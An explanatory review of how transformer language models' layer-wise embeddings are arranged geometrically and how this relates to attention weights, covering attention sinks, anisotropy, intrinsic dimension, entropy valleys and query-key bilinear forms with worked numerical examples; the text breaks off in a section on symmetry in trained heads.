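# The geometry of transformer representations and its relation to attention weights

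## What are attention weights and layer-wise embeddings?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a sequence of vectors and revises those vectors in a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use a version of it that predicts the next token of a text. Each token has its own vector at every layer, and the distances and angles between these vectors make up the geometry of the model's representations. The layers also compute attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each token's vector takes from the others. Each layer computes these weights from the current vectors and then uses them to update the vectors. Researchers study how close this link between geometry and attention is, and how much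 of a model's inner structure it reveals.

### One sentence through one layer

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces attention with the sentence "The brown capybara is sleeping now". If each word is one token, the model looks up six learned vectors, one for each word. It also needs information about the order of the words. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each word's vector to encode its position, while many later models rotate vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position.

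The six vectors then pass through the layers. The vector that stands for a token after a given layer is the token's embedding at that layer, which many papers call the hidden state. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) examines four open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. Each model has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries.

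Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, and both add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the first embedding plus everything earlier layers added. They prefer this name to "embedding" partly because they believe the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens. For example, the vector at "is" could encode that the subject is a capybara.

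The four models normalise each vector before the attention step (the 2017 design did so after each addition). Normalising brings a vector's entries to a standard spread, so the attention step receives copies of roughly equal length even when the embeddings in the residual stream differ greatly in length. Distances between the normalised copies can therefore differ from those between the raw embeddings.

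Attention itself happens in several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A head's query matrix Q and key matrix K turn a normalised embedding x into a query Qx and a key Kx. Both are much shorter than the embedding, often with 64 or 128 entries. The attention score between token i and token j is

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key and the dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The division by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would leave the next step with gradients too small for training. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights:

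αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens m that token i may attend to, so the weights of token i add up to 1. These weights depend only on the differences between the token's scores, so adding the same number to all of the scores doesn't change them. Several papers use "attention score" for the weight after the softmax.

Language models that predict the next token also apply a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever token j comes after token i. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so "is" can attend to "The", "brown", "capybara" and itself, but not to "sleeping". "The" can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, doesn't use this mask. Yeh and colleagues would expect strong attention between "capybara" and "is", the subject and its verb. In a causal model, that attention can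 go only from "is" to "capybara".

The weights settle where information comes from. Two further matrices settle what it is. The value matrix V shortens each embedding to a value, and the output matrix O maps the value back to full length. The product OVxⱼ is the projected value, the vector that token j supplies through this head. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ OVxⱼ

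Vaswani and colleagues instead described the last step as joining the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so each head contributes separately to the residual stream.

Next, the MLP transforms each token's vector separately, using the same learned parameters at every position. In Llama, Mistral and OPT, its input is the sum that already includes the attention output. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel and adds their outputs together. The usual software stores the embedding after both outputs have been added, as Viswanathan and colleagues note. The attention weights of layer 10 therefore come from the embeddings stored after layer 9, so anyone comparing weights with embeddings has to choose between the vectors that produced the weights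 and the vectors that resulted from them.

### The two matrices

The first object is the attention matrix of one head, which has a row and a column for every token. Row i holds token i's attention weights over all the tokens. For the capybara sentence, the matrix is six by six, and the causal mask sets 15 of its 36 entries to zero.

The second is the embedding matrix of one layer, which has a row for every token and a column for every vector entry. In the models above, it is six by 4,096. A layer has one embedding matrix but one attention matrix per head. Each head applies its own query and key matrices to the same embeddings, so one arrangement of embeddings can produce many different attention patterns.

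Three measures describe how two rows x and y of the embedding matrix lie to each other. The dot product x · y grows with the lengths of both vectors and with their agreement in direction. The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths; it keeps only the direction and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. One identity ties them together:

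‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x · y

If all vectors have the same length, a larger dot product always means a smaller distance, and the three measures rank pairs in the same order. When lengths vary, the rankings can differ. Yeh and colleagues had this problem when they plotted queries and keys in one space and wanted distance on the plot to reflect attention.

A good reason to work with lengths, angles and distances rather than single vector entries is that rotating the whole residual stream changes the entries but preserves these measures. Elhage and colleagues point out that, layer normalisation aside, such a rotation would not change the model's behaviour if every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it were rotated too.

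The singular values of the matrix describe all the embeddings together. The first is the square root of the sum of the rows' squared projections onto a line through the origin, chosen to make that sum as large as possible. The second is defined the same way for lines at right angles to the first, and so on. When the first singular value is much larger than the rest, nearly all embeddings lie close to a single line, so the set is close to one-dimensional even though each embedding has 4,096 entries.

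### An example with three vectors

Suppose three tokens have the embeddings a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (0, 1), each of length 1. The cosine between a and b is 0.8, and the distance between them is 0.63. For b and c, the cosine is 0.6 and the distance is 0.89. The vectors a and c are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, and their distance is 1.41.

Now send them through a head in its simplest form. The product of its query and key matrices (the query-key matrix) is the identity, so the score is just the dot product of two embeddings. The scaling is 1, and there is no normalisation. With a last in the text, so that the causal mask lets it attend to all three, its scores for a, b and c are 1, 0.8 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 2.23 and 1, which add up to 5.94, and division gives weights of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. For the order c, b, a, the full attention matrix is:

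| Attending token | weight on c | weight on b | weight on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| a | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

In this head, nearer vectors get larger weights, but trained heads have different query-key matrices and may not follow this pattern. The vector c still gets a weight of 0.17 from a, although the two are orthogonal, because softmax gives every permitted token a weight above zero. Scaling up the scores makes the weights favour near vectors more strongly. Multiplying them all by five, for example, changes a's weights to 0.73 on itself, 0.27 on b and less than 0.01 on c, without changing any embedding.

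If the projected values equal the embeddings, the head's output for a is 0.46a + 0.37b + 0.17c, or about (0.76, 0.39). Adding this to a in the residual stream gives (1.76, 0.39), which is longer than a and turned about 13 degrees towards b and c. The next layer computes its attention from this new vector.

The three original vectors extend furthest in the direction of b. Their squared extents along it are 0.64 for a, 1 for b and 0.36 for c, which sum to 2. Their squared extents at right angles to it sum to 1. The singular values are the square roots of these sums, √2 and 1, and the leading direction accounts for two thirds of the total squared length.

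### Tokens of one text, or one point per text

Studies of embeddings use "the geometry of a layer" to describe either the vectors of all the tokens in a single text or a set of vectors that each represent a whole text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures both in the same models. Its "prompt entropy" describes how widely the token vectors of one prompt spread, and its "dataset entropy" describes how widely a collection of prompts spreads when each prompt is represented by the average of its token vectors. Other researchers represent a text by the vector of its last token, which in a causal model is the only token whose vector can depend on the whole text.

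Whether a cloud contains all the tokens of one text or the last tokens of many texts can reverse a result. Viswanathan and colleagues took 2,244 texts, cut each to its first 1,024 tokens, and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each text's token cloud. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud locally. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many entries their vectors have. Shuffling the tokens, which destroyed grammar and meaning, raised the peak intrinsic dimension across the layers. Cheng and colleagues had instead found that shuffled texts gave a lower dimension for clouds of last tokens. The typical values also differ, at around 10 for the tokens of one text and around 40 for last tokens across a dataset. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to shared meaning, which relates the tokens of one text far more closely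 than the last tokens of unrelated texts.

The token cloud is more directly related to attention weights than the dataset cloud is. Tokens attend only within their own text, so no attention weight connects two points of a dataset cloud. Attention shapes the dataset cloud only indirectly, through its earlier effects within each text.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of attention although it carries little meaning. It is typically the first token of the text. In a plot of the attention matrix, it appears as a bright vertical stripe because many rows have most of their weight in that column.

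Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Averaging over 256 short sentences in Llama-2-7B, they found that tokens attend mostly to their recent neighbours in the bottom two layers and heavily to the first token in all layers above. They also tested whether the meaning of the first tokens matters. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) rose to 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when line breaks replaced those first four tokens, so position evidently matters far more than content. In their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define sinks partly by the mismatch between the attention they receive and the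 information they carry. They also report sinks outside causal language models, where they are separator marks in BERT and patches of plain background in image models.

The number of attention sinks counted in a model depends on the cut-off. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) count a head as having a sink at a token if the average weight that token receives from all tokens in the text is at least 0.3. The sink rate is the share of a layer's heads that meet this criterion. Su and colleagues describe a criterion that compares the total weight a token receives with the mean total over all tokens, with 1,000 times the mean as an example threshold. Since each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, the mean total is always 1 and a token's total cannot exceed the number of tokens, so no token can meet this threshold in a text of 1,000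 tokens or fewer. The two cut-offs are equal only at a length of about 3,300 tokens. Text length also matters when the cut-off for average weight is fixed. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that its sink measure tends to fall as texts get longer. Sink rates from different papers are comparable only if both the criterion and the text length match.

### Why study the two together?

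Attention weights show which tokens exchange information, and layer-wise embeddings show what information there is to exchange. The weights alone can mislead because a token's effect on the output also depends on the length and direction of its projected value. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) plotted heads of Llama-3.1-8B in which the first token acted as a sink, taking much of the attention but adding very little to the output. They then removed tokens other than sinks from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared how well different measures predicted the damage. Raw attention weights predicted it worst, and the measure that included both length and direction predicted it best. Embeddings alone show that a token's vector has changed between two layers, but not which other tokens contributed to the change or whether it came from the MLP.

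## How does the arrangement of embeddings change from layer to layer?

Studies of protein, image and language models mostly find that embeddings move quickly in the early layers, more slowly in the middle and faster again near the output. Their findings differ on the shape the embeddings take. In the early to middle layers of Llama models, for example, the intrinsic dimension of a text's tokens peaks while matrix entropy is low. The two measures respond to different features of a cloud of points, so the shape a study reports depends on the measure it uses.

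### Measuring a single layer

The mean cosine, a common measure of anisotropy, is the average cosine over random pairs of embeddings from one layer. It is near 1 when the embeddings share a direction and near 0 when their directions are spread evenly. One very large vector entry can almost entirely determine its value.

The share of the first singular direction is σ₁² / Σₖ σₖ², where σₖ is the k-th singular value of the embedding matrix. For the vectors a, b and c in the earlier example, it was two thirds. If half of a large set of unit vectors points one way and half points the opposite way, the mean cosine is about 0 but this share is 1, because all the vectors lie on one line. The share also depends on the vectors' lengths, since doubling a vector's length quadruples its weight in the sums.

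Matrix entropy takes every direction into account. If pₖ is the share of direction k, then

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, and the effective rank is exp(H)

Energy shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give H = 0.693 and an effective rank of 2. Shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give H = 0.056 and an effective rank of about 1.06, so the set is practically one-dimensional although it occupies two directions. The vectors a, b and c have an effective rank of 1.89. Some definitions use the singular values without squaring them, which would raise the effective rank in the second example from 1.06 to 1.36. Effective rank also depends on text length, because it cannot exceed the number of tokens. In Pythia 410M, Skean and colleagues found that longer prompts had higher raw entropy.

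All of these measures look for straight directions. A wire that coils through 50 dimensions can have an effective rank near 50, although its intrinsic dimension is 1. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. Let rᵢ₁ and rᵢ₂ be the distances from point i to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μᵢ = rᵢ₂ / rᵢ₁. If the points are about equally dense over this small region, the ratio follows a Pareto law,

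P(μ > x) = x^(−d) for x ≥ 1

where d is the intrinsic dimension. The maximum-likelihood estimate for N points is then

d = N / Σᵢ ln μᵢ

The average of ln μ is 1/d. On a line, the second neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is only about 1.1 times as far, because volume grows so quickly with distance that a slightly larger radius is usually enough to include another point. The estimate depends on the scale, because random noise can look like extra dimensions at very short distances. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore used a generalisation of the method that compares the distances to the second and fourth neighbours. They consider the estimates reliable only for texts of about 500 tokens or more. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't measure how far a cloud extends, since stretching it evenly leaves every ratio unchanged.

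A single long vector can set these measures against each other. Take 1,024 token vectors, all at right angles to one another, and make the first one 100 times as long as the rest:

| Measure | All vectors have length 1 | First vector has length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 | 0 |
| Share of first singular direction | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| Effective rank | 1,024 | 2.6 |

Only one of the 1,024 vectors has moved, yet the effective rank suggests a collapse. In real data, such a vector would hardly affect the intrinsic dimension, because it enters only its own ratio and those of any points that had it as a close neighbour.

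### Measuring change between layers

Neighbour overlap compares two layers by each point's nearest neighbours rather than by coordinates. It is the fraction of a point's k nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all points. A value of 1 means that every point kept its neighbours, while two unrelated arrangements of N points would give about k/N. The overlap doesn't change if the whole cloud of points moves, or if only the distances between far-apart groups change. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) applies a related measure to single documents, called "information imbalance", which describes how well the neighbours in one layer predict those in another. It also estimates intrinsic dimension separately for each part of speech.

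It is also possible to follow one token through the layers as a path. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is its embedding after layer l, the step into that layer is v⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾ − h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾. The path length is the sum of the lengths of all steps, and the turning angle at layer l is

κ⁽ˡ⁾ = arccos( v⁽ˡ⁾ · v⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ / (‖v⁽ˡ⁾‖ ‖v⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾‖) )

A token that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) has a path length of 2 and a turning angle of 90 degrees. Path length depends mostly on the layers that add long vectors, whereas the average turning angle weights all steps equally, whatever their size. Neither measure separates the contribution of attention from that of the MLP. The "curvature" in Skean and colleagues' work uses the same angle formula, but across successive tokens within a layer.

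### Narrow cones and outlier entries

Early work on the geometry of language models relied heavily on cosines. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent network. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, the mean cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply until almost any two words had a cosine close to 1 in the last layer. Anisotropy, which this mean cosine measures, generally grew with depth in the other models too, although BERT's penultimate layer was more anisotropic than its last. Ethayarajh concluded that the embeddings occupy a narrow cone, and that this is inherent to mixing context into word vectors, or at least a by-product of it.

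The cosine between two embeddings has to be compared with the average for random words in the same layer. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average. After this correction, occurrences of the same word in different sentences became less alike with depth in all three models. Function words such as "the" and "of" were among those that varied most, though they have few distinct meanings. Words in the same sentence also became less alike in the upper layers of BERT, but they remained more alike than random words. In GPT-2 they were no more alike than random words.

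Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, challenged the view that embeddings form a cone involving the whole space. Using Wikipedia text, they measured how much each of the 768 vector entries contributed to the cosine similarity between embeddings in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single entry accounted for more than 99% of the mean cosine similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the entry that contributed most had an average value of 180, while all other entries averaged about −0.08.

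They also tested whether such entries determine which pairs of tokens look similar. After they removed the largest contributor from BERT's layer 11, cosines computed from the remaining entries explained only 5% of the variance in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after they removed one entry and 23% after they removed three. Yet setting the dominant entries of the last layer to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. In these two models, a cosine can therefore mostly reflect a few entries that have little influence on the output. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

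Cosines between embeddings from the last layers had seemed to match human ratings of word similarity poorly. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the embeddings by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the late layers matched the ratings as well as the middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean alone did not help the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few entries also had an exceptionally large variance.

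The number of shared directions varies between models. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports mainly one in GPT-2 and XLNet but several in BERT and ELECTRA, another bidirectional model. A mean cosine from one of these models is therefore a poor guide to the others.

### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

Valeriani and colleagues instead examined local neighbourhoods in the representations of ESM-2, a family of protein models that fill in masked amino acids, and Image GPT, which predicts the next pixel. They averaged the token vectors of each protein or image, so each point they analysed represents a whole input.

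In the ESM-2 models, intrinsic dimension rose in the first third of the layers to about 20, 25 and 32 for models of 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for a long stretch, and rose again towards its input value near the end. Over the first 40% of the layers, consecutive layers shared only about half of each point's neighbours, but while the dimension stayed low, the larger models kept more than 90% from one layer to the next. In the Image GPT models, the dimension peaked at 25 to 32 and dropped to about 22 at around 40% of the depth. The two larger ones then had a second, shallower peak.

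As the intrinsic dimension dropped, related inputs became nearest neighbours more often. On the protein plateau, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives, compared with about 40% in the last hidden layer. In the largest image model, neighbours shared a class most often at the dip, where 35% did. Valeriani and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the layer at the minimum of intrinsic dimension when no labels are available. During training, the peak in the early layers developed before the compression in the layers after it.

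The evidence from language models was preliminary. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had three peaks and two minima, and sentences with the same sentiment were closest together at the first minimum. GPT-2 XL had no second peak like the one in Image GPT.

In the single-text clouds that Viswanathan and colleagues studied, the intrinsic dimension also rose and then fell across the layers. It usually peaked in the early to middle layers, although in OPT 6.7B the peak for an example text came around layer 20 of 32. The more finely the text was shuffled, the higher the peak. Replacing words with random ones while keeping the word order had a similar effect. In Llama 3 8B, replacing 10% of the words was enough to raise the average dimension, and the increase levelled off at a replacement rate of around 40 to 60%.

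Texts with a higher intrinsic dimension were also harder to predict. In OPT, the rank correlation between dimension and average surprisal (the negative log probability the model assigns to the actual next token) was 0.69 across the 2,244 texts. The dimension was estimated using two nearest neighbours. Earlier work on clouds of last-token embeddings found a correlation of 0.13 with the same estimator, but each of its data points was a whole dataset rather than a text. There is a plausible mathematical reason for part of the link. The last layer's embeddings determine the scores of all possible next tokens, and Viswanathan and colleagues showed in a simplified case that the expected uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the dimension of these scores. They have no general proof for real models.

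They also trained a linear classifier on the 8B Llama model's dimension profile to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. It reached 90 to 94% accuracy on three datasets with prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. On one dataset, accuracy fell to between 59 and 68% for shorter prompts. In another, the harmless examples came from a general text corpus, so the classifier may partly have detected differences in the kind of text.

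### Which layers are most useful for other tasks?

Skean and colleagues tested the embeddings of every layer on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper by Skean and others in the group, reported that choosing the best intermediate layer improved average accuracy by at least 2%.

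They then compared these results with matrix entropy. In Pythia 410M, the entropy of a prompt's tokens dropped sharply in the middle layers, forming a compression valley. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models had deeper valleys. The valley deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon settled. BERT's entropy stayed high across its layers, and Mamba's curve was flatter. The valley also appears in newer models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found that entropy in Llama 3.1 8B fell sharply after the first layer and peaked around layer 27. In Qwen3 4B, it started high, fell, and rose again to a peak at layer 28.

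Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers do well because they discard noise while keeping the information a task needs. However, their own comparison makes it hard to attribute this performance to the entropy valley, because BERT and Mamba also have intermediate layers that outperform the last one, and neither has a strong valley. Low entropy in Pythia may accompany useful embeddings without causing them.

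Skean and colleagues conclude from image models that the valley comes from training a model to predict what comes next, rather than from training it on text. AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, had a valley and performed best at intermediate layers. Four other image transformers, trained with labels, masked patches or altered copies of images, improved steadily towards the last layer.

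The results are compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that late layers are as good as middle ones after standardisation, because the tests differ. They averaged a word's vectors over hundreds of sentences and compared word pairs with human ratings, whereas the benchmark tests embeddings of whole texts. A late layer can preserve the meaning of individual words and still be a worse summary of a text.

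### Paths through the layers

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured the paths that representations take through the layers of GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. They wrote 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens and mostly averaged each prompt's token representations, so most of the paths describe whole prompts rather than individual tokens. Prompts that called for several steps of reasoning had longer paths and larger mean turning angles, at 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees), compared with 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for small variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat".

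The cosine between neighbouring layers changed in stages. In GPT-2 it was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. From about the midpoint of each network, prompts about animals, vehicles or emotions also moved closer to prompts in their own category than to other prompts.

Several controls tested whether training produced these patterns. The random-embedding control ran the prompts through untrained copies of the models. The differences in angle between kinds of prompt shrank to less than 0.05 radians, and the cosines between neighbouring layers were above 0.92 throughout. This is good evidence that the patterns depend on learned weights. The shuffled-layer control put the layers of a trained model in random order, and the gradual rise in clustering disappeared. This is a weaker test, because shuffling would remove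 any gradual change with depth, whatever its cause.

None of the controls shows that sharper turns reflect harder reasoning. Pandey and colleagues used the vector of the last content token for single-word concepts but an average for longer prompts, so comparing kinds of prompt may mix different kinds of path. Their finding that ambiguous words such as "bank" split into separate paths about a fifth of the way through the network also needs replication, because the figure's caption mentions "mock data".

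### Agreement and conflict between the measures

The studies agree most on the pace of change. Neighbour overlap in protein and image models and layer-to-layer cosines in small language models both indicate rapid change at first, then a steadier middle, then renewed change near the output. But the first token may partly explain the language result. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, an ICLR blog post, reports that the first token's vector becomes very long after a few layers of GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B and shrinks again in the last ones. Nearly every token in LLaMa-7B's vocabulary had such a long vector when it came first. In a prompt of 5 to 15 tokens, one such vector can dominate the average vector, which would turn towards it in the early layers and away from it in the last ones. This alone could produce low, then high, then lower cosines. The random-embedding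 control can't rule this out, because an untrained model may have no such vector.

The first token can also explain why intrinsic dimension peaks where entropy is low. Both measures describe the tokens of single texts in Llama models, so the conflict doesn't come from comparing different kinds of point cloud. As in the example with 1,024 vectors, one long vector can lower the entropy almost to zero while the other tokens keep a rich local arrangement. Skean and colleagues' measurements inside Pythia's layers fit this account. The outputs of attention and the MLP were only mildly compressed, and entropy fell sharply once they were added to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also attribute the entropy valley to the first token's massive activations. First tokens distort cosines in another way. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average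 cosine above 0.99 between first tokens of different texts, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 between tokens at other positions.

The kind of point cloud matters most when interpreting a high or low dimension. Shuffling has opposite effects on single-text and last-token clouds, so a layer that is "more complex" in one kind of study may not be in the other. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), for example, applies three estimators to the last tokens of many prompts, so its dimensions are not comparable with those Viswanathan and colleagues report. Averaging tokens also changes the values. In a test on images, Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging lowered the dimension but kept the overall shape of the curve.

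Model families differ even when the same measure is applied to the same kind of cloud. Entropy falls and then rises again across Pythia's layers but not across BERT's, and the dimension curves of protein and image models diverge in the later layers. The training objective probably explains part of this, but we can't predict every measure from it. ESM-2 is trained on masked sequences, as BERT is, yet its intrinsic dimension falls steeply in the middle layers.

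The point in a layer where researchers take the vectors also affects what the vectors show about attention. Valeriani and colleagues took them after normalisation, while Viswanathan and colleagues took them from the residual stream. Attention heads read normalised copies, and in the example with 1,024 vectors, normalising raises the effective rank from 2.6 to 1,024. A valley in the residual stream therefore does not by itself mean that the heads are comparing nearly identical vectors.

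## Does a high attention weight mean that two embeddings are close?

A high attention weight doesn't mean that two embeddings are close. A head computes its scores from queries and keys, which are two different projections of the embeddings, so it can give its largest weight to a token whose embedding is orthogonal to the attending token's. Some trained heads do favour similar tokens, but how strongly varies with the head, the layer and the type of model.

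### The score as a bilinear form

Substituting Qxᵢ for the query and Kxⱼ for the key gives the attention score in terms of the two embeddings:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / √d, where M = QᵀK

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the normalised embeddings and M is the query-key matrix. The expression is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each vector separately. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) describes M as an alternative metric on the embedding space. The term is loose, because an inner product doesn't depend on the order of the two vectors and never gives a vector a negative score with itself, while a trained M can violate both conditions.

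The vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (0, 1) from the earlier example show how much depends on M. With the identity as M, nearer vectors got larger weights. Now suppose the head multiplies the query's first coordinate by the key's second coordinate and by 3, so that the score for a query embedding x and a key embedding y is 3x₁y₂. Token a's scores for a, b and c are then 0, 1.8 and 3. The exponentials are 1, 6.05 and 20.09, which add up to 27.14. Without a causal mask, the attention matrix is:

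| Attending token | weight on a | weight on b | weight on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| b | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| c | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Token a gives most of its attention to c, whose embedding is orthogonal to its own, and the least to itself. Token c attends evenly to all three tokens because its first coordinate is zero, which makes all of its scores zero. The embeddings are the same as before, and only M has changed.

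### Why scores differ from similarities

The score depends on only a small part of each embedding. If embeddings have 4,096 entries and keys have 128, the rank of M is at most 128. At least 3,968 independent directions then have no effect on a token's key, however much they contribute to the distance between embeddings. In the example, a token with the embedding (50, 1) would receive the same scores as c, although it is nearly parallel to a. Queries are limited in the same way, but can depend on different directions. The cosine between full embeddings may therefore mostly reflect entries that a head doesn't use, especially in models such as GPT-2 and XLNet, where Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few outlier entries dominate the cosine.

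Swapping the two tokens can also change the score. In the example, a's score for c is 3 but c's score for a is 0. Cosine and distance are the same in either order, so neither can reproduce this difference. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) illustrates the need for direction with "the river flooded the bank" and "the bank flooded the river". A symmetric measure of how often "river" and "bank" occur together is the same for both sentences, so it can't show which one does the flooding. Separate query and key matrices allow the two directions to have different scores.

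Vector length matters too. If θ is the angle between the query and the key, the score is

sᵢⱼ = ‖Qxᵢ‖ ‖Kxⱼ‖ cos θ / √d

A longer query scales all of a token's scores equally, so their order stays the same, but a longer key can change the order. Suppose M is the identity again and c doubles in length to (0, 2). Token b's score for c rises from 0.6 to 1.2, which is more than its score of 1 for itself, although the cosine between b and c is still 0.6.

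Normalisation before the attention step removes most differences in length between embeddings, but K stretches some directions more than others, so the keys can still differ in length. Normalisation can also change the angles between embeddings. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that normalisation reduces the similarity between image patches and the token that summarises the whole image almost to zero.

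The score can also depend on position. Llama and Mistral models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which divides each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Since it rotates both queries and keys, only the distance between the two tokens affects the score:

sᵢⱼ = (Rⁱ⁻ʲ Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √d

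where R is the rotation for one position. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, describes this as a separate bilinear form for each distance. In the original settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token, while the slowest pair in a key with 128 entries turns by less than 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens. If a query and a key point the same way in the fastest pair before rotation, that pair's contribution falls to 54% of its original value at a distance of one token and becomes negative at a distance of two. The same two embeddings can thus get a high or a low score depending on how far apart the tokens are. BLOOM models instead use ALiBi, which leaves the bilinear form unchanged and subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance.

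In some heads, a token's position affects its attention weight more than its content does. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines heads that attend to tokens a fixed distance back, which produces a diagonal stripe in the attention matrix. In Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the queries of such a head lie close to a single line, and so do its keys. A token's content then has little influence on the angle between query and key, so the rotation that encodes position largely determines which tokens get the most attention.

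Softmax makes each weight relative to the other tokens present. Removing c from the example text raises a's weight on b from 0.22 to 0.86, although neither a nor b has changed. Similarly, a score of 0 gives a weight of 0.04 in a's row but 0.33 in c's row. Saponati and colleagues prove that softmax preserves the order of the scores within a row, so a larger weight in the same row always means a larger score. Weights from different rows or texts have no common scale, so comparing them requires statistical controls.

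### When attention ranks tokens by cosine

Attention ranks tokens by cosine if M is a positive multiple of the identity, all the embeddings it compares have the same length, and position has no effect. Each token's scores are then proportional to its cosines with the other tokens.

A head with 128-entry keys can't meet the condition on M in a space of 4,096 dimensions. At best, it can project the embeddings orthogonally onto a 128-dimensional subspace and take dot products there. If the projected vectors have equal lengths, the head ranks tokens by the cosines between those vectors. This ranking can differ from a ranking by the cosines between the full embeddings, unless the embeddings lie in the subspace.

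In some trained heads, tokens do attend to similar tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes a head in the first attention layer that gives high scores to tokens identical to the attending one. The part of the score that depends on the two tokens ranged from about −50 to 100, while the part that depends only on position ranged from about −40 to 0. Another head in the same layer mostly attended to the nearest tokens.

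### Symmetry in trained heads

Any query-key matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part T:

S = (M + Mᵀ) / 2 and T = (M − Mᵀ) / 2

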